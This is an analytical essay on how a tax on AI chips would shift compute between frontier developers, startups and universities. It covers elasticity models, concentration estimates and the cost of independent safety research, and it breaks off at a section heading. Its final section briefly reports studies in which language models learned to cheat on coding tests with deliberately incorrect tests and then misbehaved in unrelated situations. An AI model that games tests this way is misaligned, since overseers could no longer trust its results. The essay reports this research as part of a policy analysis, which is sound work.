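A well-known result in economics suggests that frontier developers might be more sensitive to the tax than smaller users. It concerns derived demand, the demand for something a business needs only to make something else. Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) gives the example of plasterers. Their wages are such a small part of the cost of a house that even a 50 per cent rise would barely change house prices, so builders would still hire nearly as many of them. But a large rise in the combined cost of bricks, timber and all other labour would stop a good deal of building.

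Compute is a large part of what AI developers spend. Epoch AI broke down the expenses of Anthropic and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for the others. Compute was about 70 per cent of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, 57 per cent of MiniMax's in the first nine months of that year and 62 per cent of Z.ai's in the first six months. Anthropic's share was about 61 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to figures in its prospectus, excluding equity pay and other non-cash charges.

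Universities do not publish accounts for individual research groups, but salaries often take most of a group's money. *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026) reports the computing used for one physics project. The project's use of AI models would have cost about $18,000 at list price, though the physicists had a subscription, and its 410,000 core-hours on ordinary processors were worth between $6,000 and $20,000. Together these come to less than a year's salary for one postdoctoral researcher in the United States, and a chip tax wouldn't apply to the ordinary processors. A group that trains its own models would spend a larger share of its money on compute.

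The economist John Hicks turned Marshall's observation into a formula in 1932. Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, give a simple version, for a business that can obtain its other inputs at an unchanged price:

λ = σ + (η − σ)κ

Here λ is the elasticity of demand for compute, κ is compute's share of total cost, and η is the elasticity of demand for the finished product. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the business can replace compute with other inputs, such as researchers working on more efficient methods.

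The formula is equivalent to λ = (1 − κ)σ + κη, a weighted average of σ and η. So λ depends mostly on how easily the user can replace compute when compute is a small share of cost, and mostly on whether customers will pay more for the product when that share is large.

Marshall's rule therefore holds only if η is greater than σ, as Peirson (1988) explains in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*. Suppose σ is 0.3 and η is 1.5. Raising compute's share from 15 to 65 per cent then raises the elasticity from 0.48 to 1.08. If σ is 1.2 and η is 0.5, the same change in share lowers the elasticity from about 1.10 to 0.75. It falls because a business that spends mostly on compute has to raise its product's price almost as fast as the price of compute rises, so compute becomes only slightly more expensive relative to what the business earns from it.

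The formula also assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output), and neither assumption describes frontier AI well. Chirinko and Mallick add that κ changes with the price unless σ is 1, so the formula is less accurate for a very high tax than for a low one.

Comparing a developer with a university group is harder than Marshall's rule suggests, because they differ in σ and η as well as in cost share. If a group can spend a fixed grant on anything, the amount of research it can do is inversely proportional to the cost of research, so its η is 1. If the funder sets aside part of the grant for compute alone, the group's elasticity for compute is 1 whatever its other costs. The table applies the formula to both kinds of user. The cost shares roughly match the evidence above, but the values of σ and η are only illustrative.

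| User | Compute share (κ) | σ | η | Elasticity (λ) | Cut in compute after a 25% price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer with price-sensitive customers | 65% | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.08 | 21% |
| Frontier developer whose customers keep buying | 65% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 9% |
| University group with one grant for everything and few substitutes for compute | 15% | 0.3 | 1 | 0.41 | 9% |
| University group with one grant for everything and good substitutes for compute | 15% | 1.5 | 1 | 1.43 | 27% |
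| University group with a separate compute budget | any | any | any | 1 | 20% |

Either smaller users or frontier developers could cut back more. A university group that pays for compute out of a general grant and has no good substitute for it would keep buying compute and spend less on something else, perhaps a research assistant. This would harm its research, but the harm would not appear in figures for compute.

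Small developers can spend a large share of their budgets on compute too. MiniMax spent $314 million in nine months and Z.ai spent $312 million in six, far less than Anthropic, but compute also dominated their costs. MiniMax's expenses were about six times its revenue and Z.ai's about twelve times, compared with roughly twice for Anthropic. A startup that trains models therefore depends on compute as a frontier developer does but lacks its cash, so it is more likely than a university to be the user that cuts back most.

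### What the evidence on prices shows

Nobody has published an estimate of how frontier developers, startups, universities and open-source groups each respond to the price of chips or rented compute. The nearest evidence is about the price of model access.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where many companies sell access to the same open-weight models at different prices. Each of their 32,539 observations records the tokens one company sold of one model on one day. They compared sellers of the same model on the same day, adjusted for lasting differences between sellers, and found a price elasticity of demand of 1.11 (standard error 0.22). The estimate was only 0.55 when they didn't adjust for model quality, because better models cost more and also attract more users.

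A chip tax would cause a smaller fall in total use than the elasticity of 1.11 suggests. OpenRouter customers could avoid one seller's price rise by moving to another seller of the same model, but a tax would raise every seller's costs. Demirer and colleagues say that the elasticity for the whole market is substantially lower. Some of the switching was automatic, because OpenRouter's software can choose the seller, partly on price. The estimate also covers only short-run changes, and companies may take much longer to decide how much to use AI.

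This affects η for frontier developers. If they all raise their prices together, a customer gains little by switching between them, so the relevant elasticity is that of the whole market, which is low. That supports the second premise. However, *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* predicts that demand for running AI models will be elastic, since lower prices make new uses worthwhile. Business customers were also complaining about cost by mid-2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). It cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, which concluded that the value they expected from AI "didn't arrive". Customers who already doubt that AI pays for itself are unlikely to accept every price rise.

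*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, comes closest to separating users by type. It describes overall demand as inelastic, with businesses paying high prices for important tasks while hobbyists and developers' automated pipelines favour cheap models. It bases this on the heavy use of both cheap, efficient models and expensive, capable ones. That shows different users choosing different models, but not how each group responds when a price changes. The businesses are also customers of frontier developers, so even a perfect measure of their behaviour would not show how those developers buy chips.

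*Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, an older study by Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, found that demand was extremely inelastic among companies that bought or rented whole servers and modestly elastic among those that used public clouds. If large AI companies buy servers and small ones use the cloud, this supports the premise that smaller users would cut back more. But some of the largest developers rent and some universities own clusters, and replacing office servers is a very different decision from choosing how large a model to train.

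*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) tests whether software developers use fewer tokens per request when the price rises. Its estimates range from −0.12 to +0.19 depending on the method, so they don't show whether use falls or rises. Coding agents' use rose from 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 to 118,000 in October as prices fell relative to quality, but the agents were also taking on more complex work.

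The chip shortage of 2026 can't show whether smaller users would cut back more than frontier developers, because rents rose as a result of developers wanting more compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- or fourfold. As rents climbed, Anthropic's spending on compute went from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to nearly $10 billion in the third. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. When growing demand causes a price rise, spending and prices go up together however sensitive buyers are to price. A test would need a price rise with another cause, such as a tax or a factory fire, and records of what each kind of user did next.

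The rapid growth in frontier developers' compute spending would also hide a cutback. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending increases fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At Anthropic's pace, about two months of growth would offset a 20 per cent cut. The company could respond to a tax as strongly as a university with a fixed budget and still report record spending every quarter. Frontier developers also pay attention to cost. A source told Axios in April that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money.

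The second premise is most likely to be true in the first year or two of a tax, when long contracts keep the largest developers' use steady, and for users with a fixed compute budget. Over a longer period, it depends on how much more the developers' customers and investors would pay. The evidence cannot settle that, and a frontier developer could cut back as much as a university or more.

### ITIF's claim about smaller firms

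In an ITIF article, Meghan Ostertag argues that higher compute costs would discourage companies from adopting AI, "particularly for smaller firms with fewer resources". She links to sources for several nearby claims but not for this one. The claim is also about businesses that use AI, such as an insurer that wants to detect fraud, not those that compete with frontier developers for chips.

There is some support for the idea that smaller users would cut back more. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* notes that high fixed costs favour companies that can pay for large projects themselves or reserve capacity years in advance. A small company that cannot borrow has to treat its budget as fixed, so its elasticity is at least 1. This argument is strongest for startups that train or run their own models. The hobbyists in *State of AI* also seem to watch prices closely.

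The claim that smaller users would cut back more is weaker for small businesses that use AI but don't develop it. Model access is usually a small part of their spending, and Marshall expected demand to be least sensitive to price in that situation. They can also switch to cheaper models. Demirer and colleagues find that open-weight models cost 87 per cent less than closed ones of similar measured ability. Even if a tax raised every price by 25 per cent, a business that moved from a closed model to a comparable open one would pay about a sixth of its old bill. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes a pricing model in which low-value users take the cheap open alternative and high-value users stay with premium models.

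However, not everyone switches to cheaper models. Open-weight models accounted for only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025, despite being much cheaper than closed ones. Some users of closed models may value qualities that ability tests miss, such as reliability, and some businesses may find switching too much trouble.

### Cutting back, switching and leaving

A laboratory that spends less on new chips does not necessarily lose a proportional amount of compute. It may keep its old cluster for another two years or rent older, slower chips, though the tax would tend to raise their price too. A group that switches from training a large model to adapting a small one uses less compute, but it may still answer much the same scientific question.

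A university research group that buys access to another developer's model no longer needs its own chips, because the model runs on the developer's. A count of chips by owner or renter would show compute moving from the university to the developer, even if the researchers were running more experiments than before. The researchers lose control, though, because they usually can't inspect a closed model's parameters or retrain it as they like. Cloud credits from a technology company can also fill a gap in a research budget, but *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* warns that relying on them may steer researchers towards topics that suit the provider's platform.

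Elasticities are least useful for predicting which developers will leave the field, because they describe gradual changes and some purchases are all or nothing. Suppose a laboratory needs one server with eight chips, which costs $320,000 at $40,000 a chip, ignoring its other parts. If the tax raises the price to $50,000 a chip, the server costs $400,000. A laboratory with $350,000 could have bought it before the tax but now can't, so it has no compute unless it can rent. A laboratory with $450,000 still buys one. If 20 of 100 laboratories had $350,000 and the other 80 had $450,000, their combined purchases would fall by 20 per cent, the same as if each had cut its compute by a fifth.

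## How far the largest developers' share would rise, and whether that is harmful

Five frontier developers used roughly two-fifths of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Under most plausible assumptions, a 25 per cent rise in the price of compute would change that share by a few percentage points at most, even though smaller users could lose a fifth or more of their compute.

### Who makes, owns and uses AI compute

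Chip making is far more concentrated than AI development. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* reports that Nvidia shipped 65.5 per cent of the computing capacity that five leading chip designers delivered in the last quarter of 2025, and that Google's TPUs made up most of the rest. If those five were the whole market, its HHI would be about 4,800. Akimitsu notes that US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800.

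Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. These companies use only part of their compute to train frontier models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, they rent chips to customers, supply their own AI laboratories, and run products such as the systems that choose which adverts and posts people see. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business.

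The ranking changes when chips are counted by who uses them. Epoch AI measures each developer's chips in Nvidia H100 equivalents. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) 0.62 million, or about 6.1 million in total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total at about 16 million, assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to use. On those figures, the five developers used 38 per cent of the total. Their share would be 51 per cent if chips took six months to enter use, and 31 per cent if every chip sold were already running. The estimates for individual developers are also uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million.

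The five developers together account for 38 per cent of compute use, but they contribute only about 325 points to an HHI of use because the largest of them, OpenAI, has just 11 per cent. In an HHI of chip ownership, Google alone would contribute about 600 points.

Much of the remaining 62 per cent belongs to other wealthy companies or runs the non-frontier business of Google and Meta. Nobody has published a figure for the combined share that universities, startups, nonprofits and open-source groups use.

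The largest developers' share is rising quickly even without a tax. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimated in an August 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*) that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking about 30 per cent of the compute added in 2026 and would take 40 to 50 per cent in 2027. Some of their compute comes from rivals. Anthropic agreed this year to rent all of xAI's first Memphis data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, roughly half the compute xAI was using a few months earlier.

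### The two-group formula

Suppose large users have L units of compute and small users have S. A tax raises the price that both pay by a fraction r, and each group's price elasticity of demand (εL for large users, εS for small) stays constant. Large users then buy L × (1 + r)^(−εL) and small users buy S × (1 + r)^(−εS). Dividing the first by the second gives the new ratio between them:

new ratio = (L / S) × (1 + r)^(εS − εL)

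Only the difference between the elasticities affects the ratio, so equal elasticities leave shares where they were.

If large users start with 90 per cent of compute and small users with 10 per cent, the ratio between them is 9. If the price then rises by 25 per cent, and large users have an elasticity of 0.5 and small users an elasticity of 1, the ratio becomes 9 × 1.25^0.5, or 10.06. The large users' share rises from 90 to 91.0 per cent (10.06 / 11.06). The table gives this case and three others. The evidence on elasticities does not show which is closest to the truth.

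| Large users' elasticity | Small users' elasticity | Large users' cut | Small users' cut | Large users' share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 11% | 20% | 91.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 11% | 28% | 91.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% | 90.0% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 28% | 20% | 89.0% |

When small users lose 20 to 28 per cent of their compute, the large users' share rises by less than two points. In the last row, small users lose 20 per cent but their share rises, because large users lose even more. Judged by market share, the tax would appear to have helped a small laboratory, even though it can now run only four experiments for every five it ran before.

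For unequal cutbacks alone to raise the large users' share from 90 to 95 per cent, the two elasticities would have to differ by about 3.3, far more than in any of the evidence. A heavier tax would raise the share somewhat more. If the price of compute doubled, elasticities of 0.5 for large users and 1 for small users would take the large users' share to 92.7 per cent, and small users would lose half their compute. A 25 per cent chip tax would raise rental prices by perhaps 4 to 13 per cent, which would take the share to 90.5 per cent at most.

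The 90/10 split is only an illustration, and it may understate how much shares would move, because a given change in the ratio moves shares most when the two groups start out equal. With elasticities of 0.5 for the frontier developers and 1 for everyone else, the developers' share would rise nearly three points, from its actual 38 per cent to 41 per cent. But much of that gain would come from banks, advertisers and cloud customers, many of them as rich as the developers.

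Two of the complications discussed earlier would make the large users' share rise more. First, the price may not rise equally for everyone. If small users paid 25 per cent more and large users only 5 per cent more, perhaps because the large users made their own chips or had fixed-price contracts, the large users' share would rise from 90 to 91.5 per cent even if both groups had an elasticity of 1. Second, there may be a shortage in which sellers charge less than buyers would pay. Large users would then take whatever compute small users gave up, so if small users lost a fifth of theirs, the large users' share would rise to 92 per cent and their total compute would grow.

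All these changes are small compared with the growth already under way. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers with 20 per cent of the world's compute whose capacity grows a third faster than the total, which would double their share in two and a half years. With elasticities of 0.5 and 1, a tax would raise their share from 20 to 21.8 per cent. Without a tax, they would reach that share in under four months at the same rate of growth.

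Growth makes up for the loss much sooner for some users than for others. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so a little over two months of growth makes up for a 20 per cent loss. Most of that growth comes from companies spending more, so a laboratory with a fixed budget gains only from improvements in chips' value for money, which Epoch AI puts at about 30 per cent a year. That laboratory would need about ten months to make up the same loss, and longer in a year like 2026, when rents rose.

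Differences in budget growth have already widened the gap between large and small users of compute far more than a tax could. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. If a laboratory's budget stayed the same over that time, its spending would have fallen about ninetyfold relative to Anthropic's. The 25 per cent price rise in the first row of the table would widen that gap by a further 12 per cent.

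### When small users drop out

The formula assumes that users trim their use, but some may stop altogether. This adds to concentration if they had more compute than an even cut would have removed. Suppose that half of the small users' compute belongs to groups that can barely afford to work at a useful scale. The tax pushes all of them out, the other small users cut back by 20 per cent, and large users cut back by 11 per cent. Large users then have 80.5 of the original 100 units of compute and small users have 4, so the large users' share is 95.3 per cent. The rise in their share is more than five times the rise in the first row of the table.

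Market shares would understate the harm if the tax pushed some groups below the minimum scale they need. How likely this is depends on how many groups are close to that minimum. For example, a group might need 100 chips for a training run and be able to afford 110. After a 25 per cent price rise, it could afford only 88. That is 20 per cent fewer chips, but if the run can't work with fewer than 100, the group has lost all of its useful compute.

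Most minimums are less rigid than this. Five groups that have each lost a fifth of their compute could pool the rest and run four projects at the old size. A group can also wait, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, by the figure Dwarkesh Patel uses. At that rate, a project that is 20 per cent short should become feasible in two or three months. Waiting doesn't help a group that wants to study training at the scale of the newest models, since that scale keeps rising. But few universities or small startups could train at that scale even without a tax.

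Dropping out is a more serious risk among mid-sized companies, which train large models without a frontier developer's cash. If several of them dropped out, the number of independent developers would fall by much more than one would expect from the small users' share of compute.

The cloud business could also concentrate faster than AI development does. CCIA, a technology lobby group, assumed that a 25 per cent tariff would stop or delay 10 per cent of building by the largest cloud companies and 40 per cent of building by developers who rely on borrowed money. If the five largest owners accounted for 71 per cent of new building and borrowers for the rest, those cuts would raise the five largest owners' share to 79 per cent. CCIA gave no evidence for its two percentages, and not every smaller owner relies on debt, so 79 per cent is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Still, the calculation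 suggests that a tax could leave smaller users with fewer cloud providers to choose from, even if the frontier developers' share of compute use hardly changed.

### From compute to capability and users

A developer with ten times as much compute does not have a model ten times as good. On Epoch AI's index of ability, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026. Chinese developers make many of the leading open-weight models, and China gets less than 10 per cent of the world's new compute, according to Dwarkesh Patel's interview.

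Open-weight models limit the harm that a tax could do to smaller users. A startup that could never have trained a frontier model can download one a few months older and adapt it cheaply. This benefit depends on somebody continuing to pay to train such models and give them away. The developers who do this are mostly large companies too, so the spread of open-weight models is better evidence of competition among big developers than of how well small ones are doing.

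Model use doesn't closely follow compute either. In July 2026, the largest provider on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, handled 19 per cent of its tokens, and Akimitsu calculated an HHI of about 1,150, equivalent to fewer than nine companies of equal size. In the week of 16 to 22 November, two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek processed about 80 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026). That 38 per cent share alone adds nearly 1,500 to the index, more than the entire July figure. Use therefore became much more concentrated in four months, around a company that isn't among the five biggest users of compute identified by Epoch AI.

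Token counts, however, overstate cheap models' share of the market. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), a newer and larger study than the one cited earlier, finds that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from under a third to 78 per cent in a year, while closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money. OpenRouter's customers are also unrepresentative, because they shop around between models. OpenAI alone serves about a billion users, most of whom don't use OpenRouter.

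Concentration is falling by some other measures and rising by others. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that the combined share of open-model downloads held by Google, Meta and OpenAI fell steeply from 2022, as people turned to independent developers and, more recently, to Chinese companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted business relationships between AI organisations from December 2022 to June 2026, and found that concentration rose even as more organisations joined, with the highest level in compute and hardware. Because it counted every relationship equally, regardless of dollar value, the paper predicts that weighting by revenue would give a higher figure.

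### From compute to market power

A company has market power if it can keep prices well above costs without losing customers to rivals. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration does not reliably measure this, because an efficient company may win a large share by offering something better. So whether a larger share is harmful depends partly on whether control of compute keeps rivals out.

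In a shortage, a developer that earns much more than its competitors from the same chips can outbid them for the next batch. Dylan Patel estimates that a megawatt of compute costs $10 to $15 million a year and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 to $50 million a megawatt to get 70 per cent of the world's compute in 2028. Such bidding would raise prices for smaller users far more than a 25 per cent chip tax would.

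The same interview contains good reasons to doubt that market power is complete. Anyone can rent a rack of chips, download an open-weight model and sell access to it at a profit, at least at August 2026 rents. Patel also believes that customers keep most of the value the models create. The trading firm Jane Street, for example, gains much more from using AI than the developers gain from selling it.

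Owning chips may give a company more lasting power than using them. Google rents compute to Anthropic and competes with it, and Patel wonders whether Google, Meta or Amazon would agree to sell as much compute as the two leading developers want. An owner that refused could hold back a rival, no matter how rich. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* adds that rival models may all depend on one cloud provider or chip supplier, so a market can offer many products while a few companies control the infrastructure they run on. A chip tax would strengthen this power if it discouraged new cloud providers from building.

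### The dispute over harm

People who fear concentration worry more about private power than about prices. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* describes large AI companies as exercising a form of private governance, because their terms of service and technical choices determine what researchers may study or whose account is closed. The paper does not treat size as wrong in itself, but considers the danger greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, and its decisions are opaque and cannot be reviewed. Critics also fear the loss of outside scrutiny.

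Dwarkesh Patel argues that if compute at the leading developers grows four- or fivefold a year, and each task needs a third as much compute as the year before, the number of AI workers they can run will grow more than tenfold a year. He thinks each of the two largest could plausibly run more AI workers by 2030 than there are people on Earth. The people in charge of those companies would have enormous influence. If their AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims nobody intended, most of the world's workers, counting both humans and AIs, would share that flaw.

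One argument that concentration is not harmful is that a few developers are easier to oversee than many. Some of the oversight now under discussion is labour-intensive. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute and describes its plan to bring in outside evaluators with much the same access as its own risk teams. A government could require this of five companies but would struggle to find enough qualified people to do it at five hundred.

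With fewer developers, the race might also be less intense. In the contest described earlier, where each developer's chance of winning a prize equals its share of total compute, n equal rivals each do best by spending (n − 1)/n² of the prize's value. Five rivals together spend 80 per cent of its value, while two spend only 50 per cent. But each of the two spends 25 per cent, against 16 per cent for each of the five, so the largest projects are bigger when there are only two rivals. Whether having fewer rivals is safer depends on whether the danger comes from the total effort or from the most advanced system. This simple model also leaves out the possibility that two evenly matched rivals would watch each other more nervously than five would.

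Neither benefit follows from a flat chip tax. The users most likely to cut back or leave are universities, small startups and open-source groups, which are not racing to build the most powerful model. If they left, governments would still have the same five companies to inspect, and those companies would still have the same rivals. The argument would be stronger if the tax drove out mid-sized developers, but many of those are Chinese, and a US tax would reach them only through chips they bought or rented in America. Dylan Patel complains that safety rules already slow OpenAI and Anthropic much more than Chinese open-weight developers.

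Concentration can make oversight harder too. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a company the means and the motive to acquire political power. As developers grow richer relative to everyone else, they can more easily hire the experts a regulator needs and lobby against rules they dislike. A government that wants to control AI for its own ends can also target a handful of companies more easily than many. Dylan Patel trusts neither the government nor the heads of the two leading developers, and Dwarkesh Patel hasn't worked out what a decentralised alternative would look like.

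The case for worrying about concentration is the stronger of the two, because a tax that drove out smaller users would weaken outside scrutiny without reducing the number of competing companies. But a rise of one to three percentage points in the largest developers' share is too small to change who holds power over AI. On present evidence, the fourth premise matters mainly if many users drop out, or if the tax is high enough to keep new developers and cloud providers from entering the market.

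### A tax meant to slow frontier AI

A chip tax meant to slow frontier development will work poorly if frontier developers respond least to higher prices. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would cut their compute by 11 per cent if prices rose by 25 per cent. That would delay a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year by about a month.

Halving frontier developers' compute at that elasticity would require the price to quadruple. Small users with an elasticity of 1 would lose 75 per cent of their compute, and the large users' share would rise from 90 to 94.7 per cent. In exchange, the frontier would be delayed by about six months. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) argues from Anthropic's case that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. If the real limit is how many chips and data centres the industry can build, a tax that developers can afford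 may not slow them by even a month.

This objection and the concentration objection both depend on how sensitive frontier developers are to price compared with smaller users. If they are less sensitive, the tax concentrates compute and does little to slow them. If they are more sensitive, as in the last row of the table, the tax slows them considerably and their share falls. A critic can't consistently argue that a flat tax would both cripple America's leading developers and increase their share of compute, unless it would hurt smaller users even more.

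Large users would still pay most of the tax (91 per cent in the first row of the table), because a flat tax charges users in proportion to the compute they buy.

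## What the tax would do to independent safety research

Independent safety research uses very little compute by the standards of frontier developers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) trained models from scratch to find out whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip. Anthropic could have done that much computing in about a minute with the chips Epoch AI estimates it was using at the end of 2025.

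The fifth premise, that this kind of research would shrink, depends on researchers' budgets and on how much of their work needs compute they pay for themselves, which varies widely.

### How many chips academics can use

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable models in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. They found that academic laboratories built about 65 per cent of the most compute-intensive ones in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. They warned that academics who could no longer train large models would also scrutinise them less, and noted that many were turning to pre-trained models that companies had released.

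In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days*. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing, and 66 per cent rated their institution's computing at three out of five or lower. The sample was small and was recruited through social media and word of mouth, but Allen and Taufer still relied on the survey in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* in November 2026.

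Larger studies since then have found similar numbers of chips. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, surveyed 229 first authors of 312 papers, from 118 institutions, and also collected data from thousands of conference papers. The median paper used four GPUs, and most projects used between one and eight. Papers on pre-training, which means training a model from scratch, used significantly more. Published figures tend to be too low. Of the 140 papers the researchers could check against their authors' answers, 46 per cent had used more GPUs than they reported.

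Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing for *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. Only 11.7 per cent of the 2025 papers that reported a GPU count used nine or more. The median paper's computing capacity still rose about 14-fold between 2020 and 2025, mostly because newer chips are faster. It grew about 1.7-fold a year, much more slowly than the world's AI computing capacity.

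Researchers can also do more with eight chips than they could in 2024. Open-weight models are now close behind closed ones, so an academic can study a capable model without training it. But models that act on their own, using software tools over many steps, have become expensive to test. Besiroglu and colleagues' fear about scrutiny now applies as much to the cost of testing models as to the cost of training them.

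Universities mostly own their chips, which delays the effect of a tax. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight A100 GPUs cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving a similar one on Amazon's cloud for five years cost about $650,000. If a university replaces a fifth of its chips each year and buys 20 per cent fewer because of a tax, after the first year it has only 4 per cent fewer chips than it would have had without the tax.

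Safety researchers share those chips with every other department. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), describes typical campus clusters as having a few hundred data-centre GPUs and significant delays for users. Australian institutions have an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). If a tax made the next cluster smaller, safety researchers would mainly face longer queues.

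### What different kinds of safety research cost

Someone who tests a model through paid access pays the developer's fees and doesn't need chips. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one AI agent on eight benchmarks at about $800. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks.

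An agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so a reliable test needs repeated runs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, calculates that running everything on the leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. It estimates that testing one agent on PaperBench, which involves replicating 20 machine-learning papers, costs $9,500. These benchmarks mostly measure ability, not safety, but testing for a dangerous ability involves the same kind of expense. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the safety research group FAR.AI, suggests that testing new capabilities thoroughly and promptly might cost millions of dollars a year.

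Testers can save money by running only the most informative parts of a benchmark. According to the Hugging Face article, this cuts the cost of tests made of fixed questions by a factor of 100 to 200 while barely changing how models rank. For tests of agents, the factor is only 2 to 3.5. Safety testers may save even less, because a small sample that ranks models correctly can easily miss a rare but dangerous failure.

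Research on open-weight models can be very cheap. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which presents a safety training method for reasoning models, ran all its experiments on two H100s. At the Hugging Face article's rate of $2.50 an hour per chip, two H100s cost about $3,700 a month. Rents have risen since that article appeared in April 2026, so the current cost is probably higher.

To study a model's internals, a researcher needs enough chip memory to hold the model. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and just fits on two 80-gigabyte chips. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 25 of these chips, which is more than most academics can use at once. As open-weight models grow, this research will become more sensitive to chip prices.

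Reproducing a failure usually means training a model several times. Anthropic researchers had reported that a model which learns to cheat on coding tests can then misbehave in unrelated situations, and that telling it during training that cheating is acceptable prevents this. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, confirmed both findings on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Another outside group had found no benefit from telling the model that cheating was acceptable. Without outside replications, nobody would know that the remedy works in some settings and not in others.

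Jose and Stastny then tried to prevent the misbehaviour by first training the model on some 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as acceptable. The model said it approved of cheating, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. All four runs with the documents scored worse than all five without them. If the documents made no difference, a split that clean in that direction would occur by chance only once in 126 times. With about 20 per cent less compute, Jose and Stastny might have managed seven runs instead of nine. A perfect split between three runs and four would be much weaker evidence, because it would occur by chance once in 35 times.

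Training a model from scratch costs more. Tice and colleagues, who work at Geodesic Research, two British universities and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding documents about well-behaved AI to the training text cut how often a model chose the misaligned option from 45 to 9 per cent on one set of questions. At $2.50 an hour for each H100, each model would cost about $50,000 to train. An academic with four H100s would need about seven months to train one.

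In the same study, Tice and colleagues found that adding the documents only in the last tenth of training produced most of the benefit. Other groups could therefore start from an existing model and use perhaps a tenth of the compute, which would save them far more than a 25 per cent tax would cost. But Tice and colleagues needed the full training runs to find out that this shortcut worked.

No university or nonprofit can repeat a result at frontier scale, with or without a tax. Besiroglu and colleagues noted that the largest self-supervised model from an academic team used less than 1 per cent of the compute used by the largest industrial model, even though the team had access to a national laboratory's supercomputers. Developers' own safety research is also on a larger scale than independent work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer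 that gives 5 per cent of its compute to safety research. That percentage is an assumption, but at Anthropic's recent rate of spending it would come to about $2 billion a year, enough to train 40,000 of the models that Tice and colleagues studied.

### A $500,000 grant

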